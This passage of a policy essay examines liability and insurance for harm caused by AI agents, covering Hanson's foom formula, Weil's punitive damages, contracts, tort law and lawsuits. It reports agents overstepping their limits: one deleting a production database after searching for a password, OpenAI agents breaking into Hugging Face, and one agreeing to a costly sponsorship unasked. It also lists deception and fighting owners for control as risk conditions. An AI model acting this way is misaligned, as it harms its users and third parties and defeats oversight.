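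If habit is the problem, we should expect deployers who recover from a mishap to give agents at least as much access as they did before it. Crane said that the deletion hadn't changed his overall view of AI, but his company may still have restricted what its agents can reach. Tool makers could test this by comparing customers' permission settings before and after such incidents. Anyone who holds this view also has to explain the training pauses that followed agent incidents in 2026, since pausing gives a developer's rivals time to catch up.

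## The view that small losses protect only if the law enlarges them

A third group thinks small failures could make companies careful, but only if those failures cost them much more than they do now. A company that pays only for the damage its agent has done can ignore the chance of a far worse accident. Robin Hanson and Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, have each proposed that courts charge a company extra when a small harm shows that the company risked a much larger one.

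### Why ordinary damages stop working

When someone wins an injury lawsuit against a company, the court normally awards compensatory damages, enough money to make up for the loss. But the victim can't collect more than the company and its insurers have. Legal scholars call a company "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay its victims in full.

Suppose a developer has $20 billion available, including insurance, and faces a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $2 million because it can lose at most $20 billion. A precaution that costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of the accident would prevent $250 million in expected harm but save the developer only $1 million. Even if the law made the developer liable for all the damage, its share of the losses, $s$ in the earlier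 inequality, would be 0.4%.

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* points out that if an accident is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger it gets. The developer's expected loss in this example would be $2 million whether the accident did $50 billion or $50 trillion in damage. This matters a great deal if Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is right that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

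*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect. But Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that it is the main problem with AI developers. He estimates that commercial insurers would cover one company for at most about $20 billion. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much themselves, while several AI start-ups would probably go bankrupt. His figures for the companies date from mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to who could pay today. He also suspects that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because he thinks overconfidence and the race for market share matter more.

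That is a good reason not to expect liability to solve the whole problem. The limit remains, though, because a $5 trillion accident would cost far more than the net assets of any company Trout considers.

### Hanson's formula

Hanson's *Foom Liability* is about "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, its values change without its owners stopping it, and it kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than some people are, but he wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. He thinks that for each such disaster there would be many near misses, such as an AI system that tries to hide its plans and fails. If owners had to pay more for closer misses, their efforts to avoid them would also make the worst case less likely.

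He proposes that the owner of the AI system should owe damages of

$$D = (M + H) \times F^{N},$$

where $H$ is the harm to the victims, and $M$ and $F$ are numbers that lawmakers would choose, with $M$ above 0 and $F$ above 1. $N$ is how many of these eight conditions helped cause the harm:

- the AI system was improving itself;
- it was acting as an agent;
- it had a wide scope of tasks;
- it intentionally deceived someone;
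- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values had changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole property that didn't belong to its owners.

Suppose the harm is $1 million, $M$ is $100,000 and $F$ is 2. The owner owes $2.2 million if one condition contributed and $35.2 million if five did. Because of $M$, even a close call that did only $1,000 of harm would cost the owner about $3.2 million if five conditions contributed.

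Hanson would also make liability strict, meaning that the owner pays even after taking reasonable care, and require insurance to ensure that owners can pay. He later added that much of the extra money should go to a wider group than the victims, presumably so that nobody profits from being harmed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who takes the foom scenario much more seriously than Hanson, said the scheme could help if governments enforced it worldwide.

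The formula suits catastrophic accidents less well. Several of the conditions describe an AI system pursuing its own goals, so an agent that causes harm by mistake would rarely meet more than three or four. The PocketOS deletion arguably involved an agent with a wide range of tasks and perhaps negligent monitoring, which would multiply the damages by eight at most. The formula also leaves out how much damage was possible. If the same conditions applied, an agent that wiped $1 million of car rental records would cost its owner the same as one that wiped $1 million of records at a national payment system.

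In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts it would limit them much, because many of the formula's conditions are matters of degree, and he sees no good reason to weight them equally. If $F$ were 2, a jury that found PocketOS had monitored its agent negligently would double the damages.

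### Weil's proposal

Weil's proposal has three parts, which he was still presenting together in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) announced a talk by him.

Weil would make developers strictly liable for harm from advanced AI systems that they can't reliably predict or control. Under a negligence rule, a victim has to show that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution. Weil compares this with a driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a heavy car or should have made the trip. He thinks a court would be just as unlikely to ask whether a developer should have released its model. Strict liability already applies to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Weil wants it for AI because nobody yet knows which precautions are enough, and it would give developers a reason to look for better ones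 or to wait.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) also proposes requiring developers to carry insurance, with the amount rising as their models gain potentially dangerous abilities. A developer could deploy a system only if it found an insurer willing to cover it at an affordable price, or investors willing to put up the money instead. A developer that thought its system was harmless would still have to convince someone more cautious.

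Neither of these measures addresses harm too large for any insurer to cover. Weil would address it with punitive damages, which courts add to compensatory damages, usually to punish malice or recklessness. Courts would award them when an AI system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done much more. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial tricks people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion. Divided among the 100 people, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

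The developer in the earlier example was creating $500 million a year in expected harm that it would never pay for. If its agents cause ten equally informative mishaps a year, each victim would receive $50 million in punitive damages. The precaution that halves the risk would still cost $50 million a year, but it would save the developer about $250 million instead of $1 million.

Some mishaps reveal more than others about the larger danger. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing up the total. Writing $U$ for the expected uninsurable harm, one victim's punitive damages would be

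$$S = U \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}.$$

$C_P$ is the victim's compensatory damages, and $C_T$ is all the compensable harm the developer could expect to cause. $E_P$ is an elasticity that measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions halve the expected injury, the elasticity is 1 when they also halve the uninsurable risk and 0.2 when they cut that risk by only 10%. $E_A$ is the average elasticity across all the compensable harm.

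Suppose the ten victims lost equal amounts, but only five of the mishaps were deletions with an elasticity of 1. The other five were misdirected emails with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6, so punitive damages would be about $83 million for each deletion and about $17 million for each email. The total is still $500 million, but more of it falls on the mishaps that have most in common with the large accident.

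### Whether companies would suppress the warnings

A developer facing such awards might concentrate on avoiding lawsuits. It could pay for better backups, so that a customer whose database is deleted loses an hour instead of a week. As at DataTalks.Club, the backups would leave the agent itself unchanged, so fewer victims would sue but the risk of a catastrophe would hardly change.

Weil told Filan that this possibility worries him. His formula is meant to address it by ensuring that a fall in small harms doesn't by itself reduce the total charge. If the developer cuts its expected mishaps from ten a year to five but the larger risk stays the same, the punitive damages in each case rise from $50 million to $100 million. The developer escapes the charge only by eliminating compensable harm entirely. If it reduces the larger risk, it pays less even if the mishaps continue.

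The calculation works only while the developer can afford the awards. If it expected one mishap every 40 years, the punitive damages would have to be $20 billion, its entire wealth. If mishaps were any rarer, the developer would start to profit from suppressing small harms. The court would also have to recognise that the backups had left the larger risk unchanged.

Weil's formula accounts for mishaps that a company prevents, but not for those it hides. If nine of the ten victims never learn that an agent caused their loss, the developer pays $50 million in punitive damages instead of $500 million, because $C_T$ includes the hidden harm. A court could multiply the award by ten to make up for the missing cases, which Weil accepts as a use of punitive damages, but it would need to know how many cases were missing. The proposal also gives developers a much stronger incentive to hide losses. By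 hiding the cause of a customer's $1 million loss, a developer would save $1 million if it were liable only for compensation, but $51 million under Weil's scheme.

### Dangers that give no near miss

The method fails completely if a danger never causes small harms first, as Weil (2024) acknowledges in *The limits of liability*. His Noema essay gives rough numbers for dangers that do. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest that anyone can insure. If there are only ten, the damages probably won't give developers enough reason to reduce the most extreme risks.

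In the running example, ten mishaps happen each year and a catastrophe is expected once in 10,000 years, so there are 100,000 mishaps for every catastrophe. A developer with $20 billion could pay its full share as long as there were at least 250 mishaps per catastrophe. If there were only ten, each award would have to be $500 billion.

When Filan raised this problem, Weil answered that the lawsuits don't have to happen. A developer that expects to pay for near misses has a reason to prevent them, and if it succeeds, nobody sues. This helps when near misses are likely, but a developer that correctly expects no near misses before a catastrophe won't expect to pay damages for them either.

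Filan was mainly worried about very capable systems that could do something terrible and get away with it. Accidents can also come without warning, even though they involve no concealment. A faulty model update could make thousands of agents at different companies fail on the same day, with no smaller failure beforehand. Weil thinks that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve systems before release, as they do with new medicines.

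### Whether courts could do the calculation

A jury would have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects juries to improvise these estimates, which would vary widely. He also thinks it may be hard to find small harms associated with the uninsurable ones. He argues that companies would get such a noisy signal that they might do better to invest in lawyers than in safety.

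Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk needs an estimate of the risk, even an unstated one, and that a jury at least has an actual failure to study. In his view, the jury should estimate how large a reasonable person would have thought the risk was when the company deployed the system, without assuming that anyone could have predicted this particular failure. He thinks fairly rough awards would be good enough, as long as juries don't consistently err in one direction.

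That condition is hard to meet. Suppose the right estimate is 1 in 10,000, and three juries choose 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Two of them are wrong by a factor of ten in opposite directions, but their errors don't cancel out. The three awards would be $5 million, $50 million and $500 million, which average $185 million, nearly four times the correct figure. With risks this uncertain, honest errors could easily make developers pay too much.

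Trout would instead have developers pay the government a fee before training a large model. The fee would be based on a survey of experts that rewards honest answers. Everyone would know the amount beforehand, and no victim would have to sue. But the fee would still depend on estimates of the same unlikely disasters, and the experts would make those estimates without having seen the system fail.

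Courts might not allow Weil's awards. They usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the US Constitution limits how far these can exceed compensation. In Weil's drug trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. He told Filan that courts are unlikely to make the change on their own. The economists Polinsky and Shavell had already argued for basing punitive damages on the chance of escaping liability, and courts didn't adopt that approach. Weil puts more hope in legislatures, which can drop the recklessness requirement and announce the new rule before anyone is harmed. A statute might also ease the constitutional problem by giving companies fair notice.

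### Critics of strict liability

Strict liability would be a smaller legal change, but Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worry that it could hold back innovation. Weil answers that it would discourage a system only when the risks outweigh the benefits. If AI brings benefits that developers can't charge for, he would rather subsidise those directly than let developers leave other people to bear the harm. He also says strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care, which experts in the field are still working out.

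The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) objected to a strict liability bill, arguing that a model's original developer knows little or nothing about how others use it and has little control over that use. This is partly true of the PocketOS case, since Anthropic didn't decide what Crane's agent could access. But Anthropic trained the model that searched for a password, and only Anthropic could retrain it. Making the developer pay for all losses would give PocketOS less reason to guard its tokens, so the rule's effect depends largely on whether the developer still pays when the deployer has been careless.

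Liability has other gaps. Weil notes that developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and that government agencies, which often can't be sued, have less reason to fear liability. He also thinks companies would still do too little safety research, because rivals can use the results without paying for them.

### Bills and cases so far

As of early October 2026, neither Hanson's formula nor Weil's punitive damages appears to have become law anywhere, and no court appears to have made a company pay for a catastrophe that its AI system could have caused but didn't.

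Rhode Island has come closest to adopting the strict liability part. A 2025 bill would have made developers liable for harm to people who weren't using the AI system, and the Rhode Island General Assembly (2025) published Weil's endorsement of it. BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists the Senate version as dead in June 2025. Legislators tried again in February 2026 with *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026). This bill would have made even a careful developer liable when its AI system did something that would be negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if a person did it. The developer could avoid liability by showing that the system had met the standard expected of a person doing the same job. It also wouldn't have been liable if the user's negligence had caused the system's conduct, so the car rental firms in the PocketOS case might have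 recovered nothing from Anthropic. The bill didn't require insurance or allow damages for harm that hadn't happened. Castro (2026), in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI*, reports that a House bill for people injured by AI failed that session.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would make developers of the largest models strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. It would stop developers from using contracts to pass this liability to the businesses that deploy their models. The bill adds up property damage over twelve months, so just over 5,000 mishaps costing $200,000 each could qualify if one model caused them all. But it doesn't charge for near misses or require insurance, so the developer with $20 billion would still have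 an expected loss of only $2 million from the $5 trillion accident.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would move the law in the opposite direction. According to PPC Land (2026), it would protect developers of the most advanced models from civil liability when their models contribute to catastrophes of about the same size, and OpenAI supports it. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it opposes the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic prefers another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have developers publish safety plans and create a system for reporting incidents.

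## Who is legally liable when an agent causes damage

Until legislators pass bills like these, anyone who loses money to an AI agent must rely on older law. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by a US law firm, points out that no federal statute covers liability for AI agents. Courts apply contract law, negligence, product liability and anti-hacking laws. When one business sues another, the contract usually matters most, because it can limit what the injured business recovers even if the other side was careless.

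### What the contracts allow

In a disclaimer, a seller declines to promise that its product will work properly. A cap sets the most the seller can owe if the product doesn't work properly. Under an indemnity, one party agrees to pay the other's legal costs and damages when an outsider sues.

Anthropic's contract with business customers caps what Anthropic owes them and requires them to indemnify it against some lawsuits. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, a customer in May 2026 could recover at most what it had paid Anthropic in the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost data, revenue or profits. ConductAtlas also says that if an outsider sued over the customer's inputs, or over a use that broke Anthropic's rules, the customer would have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any damages. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so such a lawsuit could cost the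 customer much more than Anthropic would owe for a failed service.

Those rules are getting stricter. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) describes a new Anthropic usage policy, in force from 12 November 2026, that requires human oversight of high-impact decisions about people's rights and wellbeing. The policy also covers the end users of products built on Claude, so a business could break it through its customers' behaviour. The July 2026 version of another set of Anthropic's terms forbids users to rely on an agent's actions when buying or selling securities, so a user whose agent made a ruinous trade would already have broken the contract.

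Dickinson Wright says another clause makes business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The clause is in the updated terms of a large provider that the firm doesn't name. The firm thinks businesses are caught between legislators who want to hold AI companies liable and AI companies that are passing the liability on to their customers.

In the earlier example, a mishap cost $200,000, and the tool maker would pay for an approval step only if it bore at least about 31% of the losses. If the deployer pays $10,000 a year in fees and the contract caps liability at 12 months of fees, the maker's share is at most 5%. At that share, the maker would need 6,250 deployments for the step to pay for itself. If the contract also excludes liability for lost data, the maker might owe nothing.

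In 2025 the California Supreme Court held, in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw*, that a contract can't cap damages for wilful injury. That exception probably doesn't cover an agent's wrong guess, because the company behind the agent didn't intend the harm.

### Negligence, products and purely financial loss

Tort law covers wrongs that don't depend on a contract. To win a negligence claim, the injured party must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take a reasonable precaution, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Foreseeability is hard to apply to agents because, as Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI*, developers can't predict which mistake a model will make and users can't predict which steps it will take. Some scholars answer that foreseeing the general type of failure is enough. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but says it doesn't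 settle how a court should divide the fault.

Publicity probably makes these claims easier to prove over time. After the PocketOS deletion made headlines, a tool maker would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent deleting a production database. A mishap can therefore increase the legal risk for companies that weren't involved in it, if they can be sued.

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even without proof of carelessness. In design defect cases, US courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, and an approval step before deletions is an obvious candidate. It's less clear whether an agent is a product. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the Restatement, an influential summary of US law, whose definition of a product refers to "tangible personal property", which describes software poorly. Even so,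 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in 2025, according to Dickinson Wright.

The biggest obstacle is the economic loss rule. A person who suffers financial loss without injury or property damage usually can't recover it in negligence or product liability. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that local businesses couldn't sue in negligence for income they lost after a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles. Courts worry that a single accident can affect the income of an almost unlimited number of people, with no clear place to limit liability.

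The rule has exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the same court let an airport restaurant sue a contractor whose late renovation had lost it business, because the work was meant for that restaurant and the loss was easy to foresee. People can also often recover financial losses caused by a careless false statement. The rule doesn't apply if an accident damages property other than the product itself, so its application can depend on whether deleted data counts as damaged property. US courts haven't settled that question.

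### What PocketOS could claim

After Railway recovered the data, PocketOS could claim little more than the cost of the disruption and any compensation its customers might demand. Anysphere, Anthropic and Railway are all based in San Francisco, so California law is a reasonable guide, although a contract can specify another state's law.

If Cursor's terms cap damages at a year's fees, as Anthropic's do, PocketOS would recover only a small part of its losses from Anysphere. PocketOS could argue that Cursor was defective because it let an agent run a destructive command without approval, but a court would probably hold PocketOS to the contract. A misrepresentation claim might do better if Cursor's marketing promised a safeguard the product lacked. Anysphere would reply that PocketOS left a production key where the agent could find it, and a California court hearing a negligence claim would reduce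 the damages by PocketOS's share of the fault.

PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so it probably had no contract with Anthropic that capped its claim. It could sue in tort, but to win it would probably have to persuade a court that a language model is a product, that searching for an unrelated password is a defect, and that deleted business records are damaged property. Even then, Anthropic might be able to use its indemnity to recover the money from Anysphere, its customer.

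Railway has a good contractual defence because it stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes the backups. Crane could argue that the page for creating tokens misled him, and Abdelwahab conceded that the page made the right choice hard to see. Crane probably couldn't use Railway's new 48-hour delay to prove negligence, since US courts generally don't accept later repairs as evidence of it. This rule is meant to stop companies from putting off repairs for fear of lawsuits, and it is one place where the law clearly helps people learn from small accidents.

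The car rental firms' most promising claim is against PocketOS, which they paid for a service that failed on a working Saturday, though PocketOS's terms may cap that claim. The firms had no contract with Anysphere, which makes Cursor. If they lost only income, a claim against Anysphere, Anthropic or Railway would probably fail for the same reason that the claims by businesses near the gas leak failed. The *J'Aire* exception would be hard to use because Anysphere built Cursor as a general coding tool rather than for the rental firms. A traveller whose booking had vanished could ask the rental firm for a refund, and the firm could try to recover that money from PocketOS. If PocketOS then tried to recover it from its own suppliers, it would face the limits in their terms.

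### Blaming the agent

The best-known ruling on whether a company can blame its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, and the airline refused the refund. International Business Times' *AI Safety for Business* recounts that Air Canada argued it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal called this argument remarkable, held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

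The ruling binds only Moffatt and Air Canada. The case was easier because it concerned something a chatbot wrote, and a careless false statement is one of the exceptions to the rule on financial loss. In June 2026, a German court similarly held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the answers themselves. Neither case settles who pays when an agent deletes something or spends money.

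In California, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. If the car rental firms sued, PocketOS couldn't blame the agent's autonomy, but it could argue that Railway was at fault. Yao makes the broader point that AB 316 rules out one defense without deciding how the developer and the user should split the damages.

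Yao would divide liability according to how far the agent had departed from its assignment. An employer normally pays for harm that employees do in the course of their work, but not when they go off on business of their own, which lawyers call a frolic. If an agent changes its subgoals or makes tool calls without the user's approval, Yao would similarly shift responsibility towards the company that built it. The PocketOS deletion seems to fit that description. But Dickinson Wright notes that the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, and concludes that the user can't plead a frolic. A court that followed this reading would leave more of the loss with PocketOS.

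No court appears to have ordered anyone to pay damages for an unauthorised action by an AI agent. People may pay without going to court. Yao describes Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

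### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in, under California's computer crime law. The case might produce a ruling. The nonprofit relies on AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted alone. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

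The case is a poor test of who pays for the damage to Hugging Face, because the nonprofit suing OpenAI could win without OpenAI paying for it. Hugging Face isn't part of the case, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. The nonprofit says it was harmed by having to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public. It wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

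The nonprofit's claim also has to deal with intent. The California law covers someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI switched off safeguards during the test and then supervised the agents poorly, which sounds more like carelessness than knowledge. The main federal hacking law has a similar problem. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that these laws are poorly suited to holding anyone liable for what agents do. On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make the companies that build and run agents civilly and criminally liable when the agents hack something.

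### What the EU counts as damage

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive avoids some of these difficulties. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and defines software as a product, including AI and cloud software. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one. The company can't use a contract to exclude or cap its liability to the injured person. If a faulty model makes an agent defective, the model's developer may be liable alongside the tool maker.

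The limits are in the list of losses it covers:

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury, or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to someone's private belongings | Yes |
| Deletion of someone's family photos | Yes |
| Deletion of a business's booking records | No, because the data is for professional use |
| A mistaken payment or lost income, with no other damage | No |

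Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so PocketOS and any incorporated rental firm would get nothing from it even if they were in Europe. They would have to rely on their contracts and national law. A tool maker whose agents work mainly for businesses faces much less liability risk under the new rules than one that sells an assistant for tidying people's home computers.

### The FTC's position and investigation

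The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for an injured customer to sue. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that he would resist describing agents as having "wills and desires of their own". According to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, his remark implies that the developers who instruct agents would be liable. He wants to use existing law, and suggested that the FTC's power to act against companies that conceal data breaches could extend to AI developers.

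Ferguson's remarks are less clear about who is liable when several companies are involved. "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct," he said, according to Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026). OpenAI both made and used the agent in the Hugging Face breach. In the PocketOS case, PocketOS was the company using the agent. Ferguson also said that audit trails showed agents doing what people told them to do, but nobody told Crane's agent to delete anything.

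Ferguson's record suggests that he wouldn't automatically blame the developer. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, a writing service whose software could generate fake reviews. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that he thought a company should be liable for such misuse only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would break the law. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay, which had deceived customers about what its AI could do. By this reasoning, a company that advertised a safeguard its agent didn't have would face more legal risk than one that sold a risky agent honestly.

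The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but didn't say whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). About two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for marketing material and documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. A developer would therefore probably face years of supervision rather than a large fine.

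### Whether liability slows useful innovation

Making developers pay more could discourage them from building useful things. The business scholar Michael Porter argued in 1990 that US product liability was so extreme and uncertain that it held back innovation. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, review the evidence and give a simple model of how hard a company will work on a new technology:

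$$x^* = (b_N - b_O) + (r_O - r_N)H.$$

Here $b_N$ and $b_O$ are the expected profits from the new and old technologies, $r_N$ and $r_O$ are their chances of injuring someone, and $H$ is what an injury would cost the company. Liability discourages riskier inventions and encourages safer ones. Suppose a new agent adds 0.2 to profit but raises the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.3. Doubling $H$ from 0.5 to 1 then cuts the company's effort from 0.1 to zero. If the new agent instead lowers the chance of harm to 0.05, the same change in $H$ raises the effort from 0.225 to 0.25.

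The evidence is thin, but it broadly suggests that liability encourages innovation. Viscusi and Moore studied large US manufacturers between 1980 and 1984 and found that companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, except where those costs were very high. Galasso and Luo found that medical device patents fell by 15% on average in US states that capped some of the damages doctors could owe for malpractice, though the most valuable patents weren't affected. The drop was apparently because doctors had less reason to buy equipment that reduced their risk of being sued.

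Their study of medical implants is more worrying. Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont's revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. It won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost over $40 million. Many suppliers left the market, and new implant patents fell substantially. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or selling the implants.

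A model developer is in some ways like DuPont, a rich company whose product goes into things that other companies design. If anyone harmed by an agent could sue the developer, it might stop selling to small tool makers it can't supervise. But DuPont could give up the implant business without losing much revenue, whereas selling access to models is most of what Anthropic does. A developer also has far more influence over an agent's behaviour than DuPont had over the design of a jaw implant. The implant case is a good argument against making developers pay for all the damage, but a much weaker one for letting them pay almost nothing.

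### Who pays for the next mishap

PocketOS is the party most likely to bear the loss, so it has good reason to keep passwords away from its agents in future. Anysphere and Anthropic were best placed to change how the agent behaves, but under current law they would probably pay little or nothing.

Who is legally liable may matter less than it seems, because deployers who keep losing money to agent failures could press tool makers for safer agents, as doctors apparently did with medical devices. That pressure may be weaker for agents, though, because a small company can't compare two coding agents as easily as a hospital can compare two surgical devices.

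An appeal court could change this by holding that an AI agent is a product and that deleting a business's data damages its property. The economic loss rule would then no longer protect the developer from claims by a deployer it has no contract with, or protect the developer or the tool maker from claims by third parties. If a jury put 40% of the fault for a $200,000 mishap on the developer, the developer would owe $80,000 instead of nothing. The developer's 40% share would exceed the 31% threshold for the approval step. The developer might use its indemnity to pass the liability on to the tool maker, but it would then fall on the company that could add the step.

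## Whether insurance makes agents safer

A deployer that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes can buy insurance to cover part of the cost. The insurer then loses money when the agent fails, so it has a reason to find out which precautions work and to charge less to customers who take them. Weil proposes requiring developers to buy this insurance. But insurance only transfers losses that someone already bears. If Anysphere owes nothing when its agent deletes a customer's database, it has little to insure, and any insurance against that loss is paid for by the customer.

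### How insurers could reward care

In the earlier example, each deployment had a 1% chance per year of a $200,000 mishap, and an approval step prevented 80% of the losses. The expected loss is $2,000 a year without the step and $400 with it. An insurer that adds 50% for its costs and profit would charge $3,000 without the step and $600 with it. The deployer would save $2,400 on its premium by paying the tool maker $500 for the step, and it wouldn't have to work out the risk itself.

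An insurer can also learn more from mishaps than its customers can. A single deployer in this example has a mishap about every hundred years. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 such customers, half of whom use the step, and the step prevents four in five mishaps. The insurer would expect 50 mishaps a year among customers without the step and 10 among those with it. It could then refuse to cover anyone who doesn't use the step.

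*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in US anaesthesia. In response to the rising malpractice premiums of the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims and studied what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Drugs and equipment also improved over those decades, so the claims project probably doesn't account for all of the improvement.

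A post from the Institute for Law & AI gives another reason to expect insurers to help. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood has a financial reason to count that benefit, while the owner does not. Similarly, an insurer with thousands of customers who use Cursor would gain a lot by persuading Anysphere to add an approval step, even if no single customer could persuade it.

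### Why the premium may not match the risk

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are hardly any for agents. If 300 deployments run for a year without a loss, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk is below about 1%. To rule out a risk above 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 loss-free years of deployment, and the agents would have changed by then. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so it would be eight times longer when a one-year policy came up for renewal.

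One faulty model can also hit many customers at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why signing up more customers doesn't solve this. If a shared fault has probability $q$ each year, the variance of the average loss per customer never falls below about

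$$q(1-q)(E_{\text{shared}} - E_{\text{ordinary}})^2,$$

where the two $E$ terms are the average loss per customer in a year with the fault and in an ordinary year. Take 10,000 customers who each have the usual expected loss of $2,000. If their mishaps are unrelated, the average loss per customer typically strays from $2,000 by only about $200. Now add a 1% chance of a fault that costs each customer $100,000 on average. The typical deviation rises to nearly $10,000, and stays there even with a million customers. At $3,000 each, the insurer would collect $30 million in premiums and owe $1 billion in the bad year.

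For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the models. That may keep the insurer solvent, but the premium then doesn't reflect the risk of the kind of accident most likely to become catastrophic.

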